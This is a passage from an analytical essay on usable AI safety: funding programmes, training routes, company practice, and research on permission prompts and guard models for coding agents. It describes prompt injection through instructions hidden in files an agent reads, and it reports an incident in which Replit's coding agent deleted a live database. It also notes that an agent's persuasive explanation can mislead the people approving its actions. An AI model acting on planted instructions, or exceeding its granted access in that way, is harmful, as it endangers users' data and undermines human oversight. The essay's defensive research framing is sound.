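When public funders mention adoption, they tend to mean adoption of AI. DSIT (2025), the British government's announcement of another of the institute's grant schemes, connects the scheme to a plan for faster use of AI in public services. *AI Forge* describes DARPA's joint programme with the NSF on interpretability (the study of how models work inside), AI control and resistance to attack. DARPA expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The programme also aims for AI that is "understandable to its operators",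 which brings it closer to usability than most. Its research challenges draw on a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies, as DARPA (2026) reports, so people who ship products had some say in them.

The best match for the guard model study is the NSF's main security programme, which descends from Cyber Trust. *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* lists usable security and privacy as an example under one of its five topics, and cybersecurity and AI is another topic. It encourages proposals that cross topics. The NSF expects to spend $60 million a year on about 75 awards, with research projects limited to $1.2 million each.

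Even here, the study would need some changes. The NSF prefers principles that hold across different systems to results about a single platform, so the researcher should compare several guard models. Researchers also have to describe the risk or threat their work addresses, and the programme directs reliability projects without malicious or deceptive threats to other parts of the agency. A study of guard models that have to stop hostile users would easily qualify. But research on a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood a request might have to go to a different programme, because there is no attacker.

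The new version of the programme also dropped its Transition to Practice category, and the agency now suggests that applicants who want to put research into use try programmes in another directorate. Under Cyber Trust, by contrast, large centres had to plan how their results would reach deployed products. The new version did add an optional supplement of up to $50,000 for turning research into teaching materials.

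The NSF has also funded AI safety directly, through a programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures described in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The programme's last deadline was in January 2024. According to one announcement, it invested $10.9 million in foundational research on safe and resilient systems. NSF described it as helping AI advance "hand in hand with user safety". The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (June 2025) includes a section on interaction between people and AI. It advises designers to assume that users will make mistakes and try to game the system, and to use safe defaults so that no harm follows. This advice is sound, but it treats developers only as designers, when they are also users who can make mistakes, such as forgetting to act on a guard model's labels.

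Philanthropic funders have a reasonable defence for leaving usability out. Companies that sell AI have a commercial reason to make their products easy to use, but few of their customers would pay for a theory of how models come to pursue the wrong goals, so a charity that wants to fund what nobody else will should choose the theory. This defence applies to Claude Code, but less well to Llama Guard, which Meta gives away, or Inspect, which a government maintains.

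### Who trains people for it

Carnegie Mellon's lab influenced products mainly through the people it trained. The fellowships that bring newcomers into AI safety are much shorter than a doctorate. MATS, one of the best known, places fellows with mentors who work in the field, so what a fellow learns depends on the mentor.

In MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, mentors train fellows in grantmaking. Fellows might interview experts, talk to potential grantees and write part of a future call for proposals. Because Coefficient Giving's 2025 list leaned towards what its evaluators already knew, a fellow with a background in HCI could have more influence on the next list than a researcher who submits one good proposal.

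Universities offer another route. In 2022 André Calero Valdez took up a professorship at the University of Lübeck that covers both HCI and "usable safety engineering", according to his biographical note in Calero Valdez and Heine's *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, an article on how HCI can help the EU's AI Act succeed. His subjects include health software, recommender systems and social media, so his field is broader than AI safety. In the United States, the NSF expects to make about 15 education awards a year through its programme. These awards may fund teaching in skills that include trustworthy AI development and human-centred approaches to building secure systems. A university could combine the two in one course, as the 2009 training grant combined privacy, security and HCI.

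The quickest way to find researchers for usable AI safety is to recruit people already trained in usable security. Franziska Roesner, who shared the 2026 SOUPS Impact Award for work on smart homes, co-wrote the review of how agents ask for permission. Mazurek moved from studying passwords to cryptographic libraries and then chatbots. Neither needed a new doctoral programme, and their students can learn the subject by working with them.

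### Who does the work inside companies

The product teams behind Claude Code and Codex own the code, receive telemetry and can change the default, the three things that helped Chrome's team. Anthropic made auto mode the default about five months after introducing it, and OpenAI published measurements showing that its automatic reviewer reduced interruptions.

A company can do this work without having a team responsible for it. At Chrome, Felt's group published how often people heeded warnings before and after the group redesigned them. An AI company could do the equivalent by regularly reporting how often outside developers make the safe choice with each safety feature. Anthropic did this once, for one feature, in a test with 1,053 hired testers. Most of the other published figures are counts of the prompts that companies removed.

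Google and Microsoft have older teams to build on. Patrick Gage Kelley and Allison Woodruff were among the Google employees who ran the study of incident summaries, so Google has usable security researchers working on AI. Microsoft's 2024 toolkit, which covers granting permissions, comes from a group that advises product teams. Both companies could extend this work to the safety features they sell to outside developers, but these examples don't show that either has.

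Gray Swan AI, a smaller AI safety company, also has a head of user experience, who previously did user research at the language-learning company Duolingo, according to Dscout's *Build Smarter and Safer AI Products with UX* (2026). ROOST resembles Microsoft's central team because it supplies tools to many organisations but controls none of their products. Its rules engine has an advantage over a wallet card because it gives companies working software, not just advice. ROOST shares the central team's weakness, because each company still decides what the software does with a flagged message.

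### Whether it needs a field of its own

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make the fullest case for a separate field in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, and want the security side of how people and agents interact to become "a recognized subfield" where security, HCI and AI meet.

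Wang and colleagues argue that judging whether an agent's action is safe requires knowing what the user wanted, and a request like "fix this bug" leaves most of that out. A better model can't recover information that the user never gave. A second model that checks the first is open to the same attacks, such as instructions hidden in a file that the agent reads. A rule written by the user, such as one that lets the agent read only one folder, needs no guesswork, and a computer can check it instantly. They conclude that people have to stay involved, and that researchers should study how to make that involvement bearable.

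To show that researchers have neglected this, they sorted the defences into five kinds.

| Defence | Papers | Products using it, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approval of individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Rules that the user writes | 13 | 14 |
| Labels marking which data to trust | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues' counts only partly support their claim that researchers concentrate on the last two kinds, which no product uses. The three kinds in use account for 22 of the 35 papers, and user-written rules alone have as many papers as the two unused kinds together. Limits and approvals are neglected, with only nine papers between them although most products rely on them. Even this neglect may be overstated, because the search covered leading venues in security, systems, machine learning, software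 engineering and language processing, plus preprints, but not HCI conferences such as CHI, where researchers who study approval fatigue are especially likely to publish.

The opposing view is that product teams are already doing the job. All 21 products keep people involved in some way, and their makers arrived at similar designs without guidance from an established field. The basic lessons of usable security have spread too. tianpan.co (2026), a blog post about permission prompts, compares them with cookie banners and browser warnings, argues that better wording won't stop people from clicking through, and warns companies to measure how fast users' attention decays. An engineer can learn one of the main findings of usable security from this post without reading a SOUPS paper. Firefox also had a better certificate warning than Chrome before Chrome had a team to work on it.

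Convergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies may have copied one another, and an approval button is easy to build and shifts the blame to whoever clicks it. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the common mechanisms as broken. Permissions tend to widen, because each click on "always allow" adds to them, and only two of the 21 products let users narrow them again. The researchers say Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 because its settings gave it too much access. Many products also accept rules in plain English that the agent itself has to interpret and obey, which the researchers compare to asking the agent to promise to behave.

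Part of their count is also out of date. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and its classifier checks, among other things, whether the user authorised an action, which is very close to the automatic check they found in no product. It also complicates their claim that people are the only reliable source of intent. People know what they want but often fail to notice a request that goes against it, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. However, its mistakes on real cases were mostly about what the user had authorised.

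Their paper also unintentionally supports the case for a separate field, because it contains two errors that reviewers from usable security would probably have caught. It states that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings, but it cites a study of security analysts' alarms, and the rates measured in Chrome and Firefox in 2013 were well below that. It also lists simpler language among the changes that dramatically improved people's response to the warnings, although the new text alone made no measurable difference in Chrome's experiment. A designer who believed the second claim might spend months rewording prompts.

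Product teams do well on safety when it also helps sales. Customers dislike being interrupted by prompts, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all worked to reduce them and published the results. Companies have less reason to find out which mistakes people make once the prompts are gone, and even less to publish what they find. Academic researchers have started to study this for coding agents and publish in existing venues, so that work doesn't seem to need a separate field.

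The case for more outside research is stronger for guard models and testing frameworks. Developers download open-weight guard models and run them privately, so a model's maker may never learn if half of its users log the labels without acting on them. The makers of Python's cryptographic libraries were in the same position until researchers watched 256 programmers use the libraries. That study needed a grant and a team that knew how to run experiments on developers, but it didn't need a new symposium.

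### Where the comparison strains

AI products change faster than academics can publish studies of them. A researcher who submitted a study of Claude Code's permission prompts to SOUPS in February 2026 would have presented it in late August, after auto mode had replaced the prompts as the default on individual and team plans. An NSF project can last four years. Browser warnings changed more slowly, so laboratory results from 2009 could still guide a redesign in 2014.

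Findings about one version of a prompt will therefore go out of date quickly, but a good test can remain useful after the product it was built for is gone. With each new release, anyone with access to the software can insert a dangerous command into a session and count how many people catch it. Ortloff's team benefited in the same way from the 2015 security survey, whose questions were still useful after the advice had changed.

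There are few AI companies, just as a handful of browsers decided what warnings most people saw, which let Chrome's team help many people at once. Passwords are harder to improve because thousands of websites set their own rules. Because few vendors design permission prompts, one good default can reach a large share of developers. But outside researchers also depend on these few companies for telemetry, and some of the same companies help pay for safety research. UK AISI lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the Alignment Project's supporters.

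A deeper difference is who writes the message. Chrome writes its own certificate warning and has no stake in whether the user continues. A coding agent both asks for permission to run a command and explains why it needs to. If the agent has misunderstood its task, or an attacker has planted instructions in a file it read, a clear and persuasive explanation makes the prompt more dangerous. NEAT's advice to explain the decision assumed that the explanation would be honest. For agents, the explanation should come from something the agent can't influence, such as a file system that records what each command changed.
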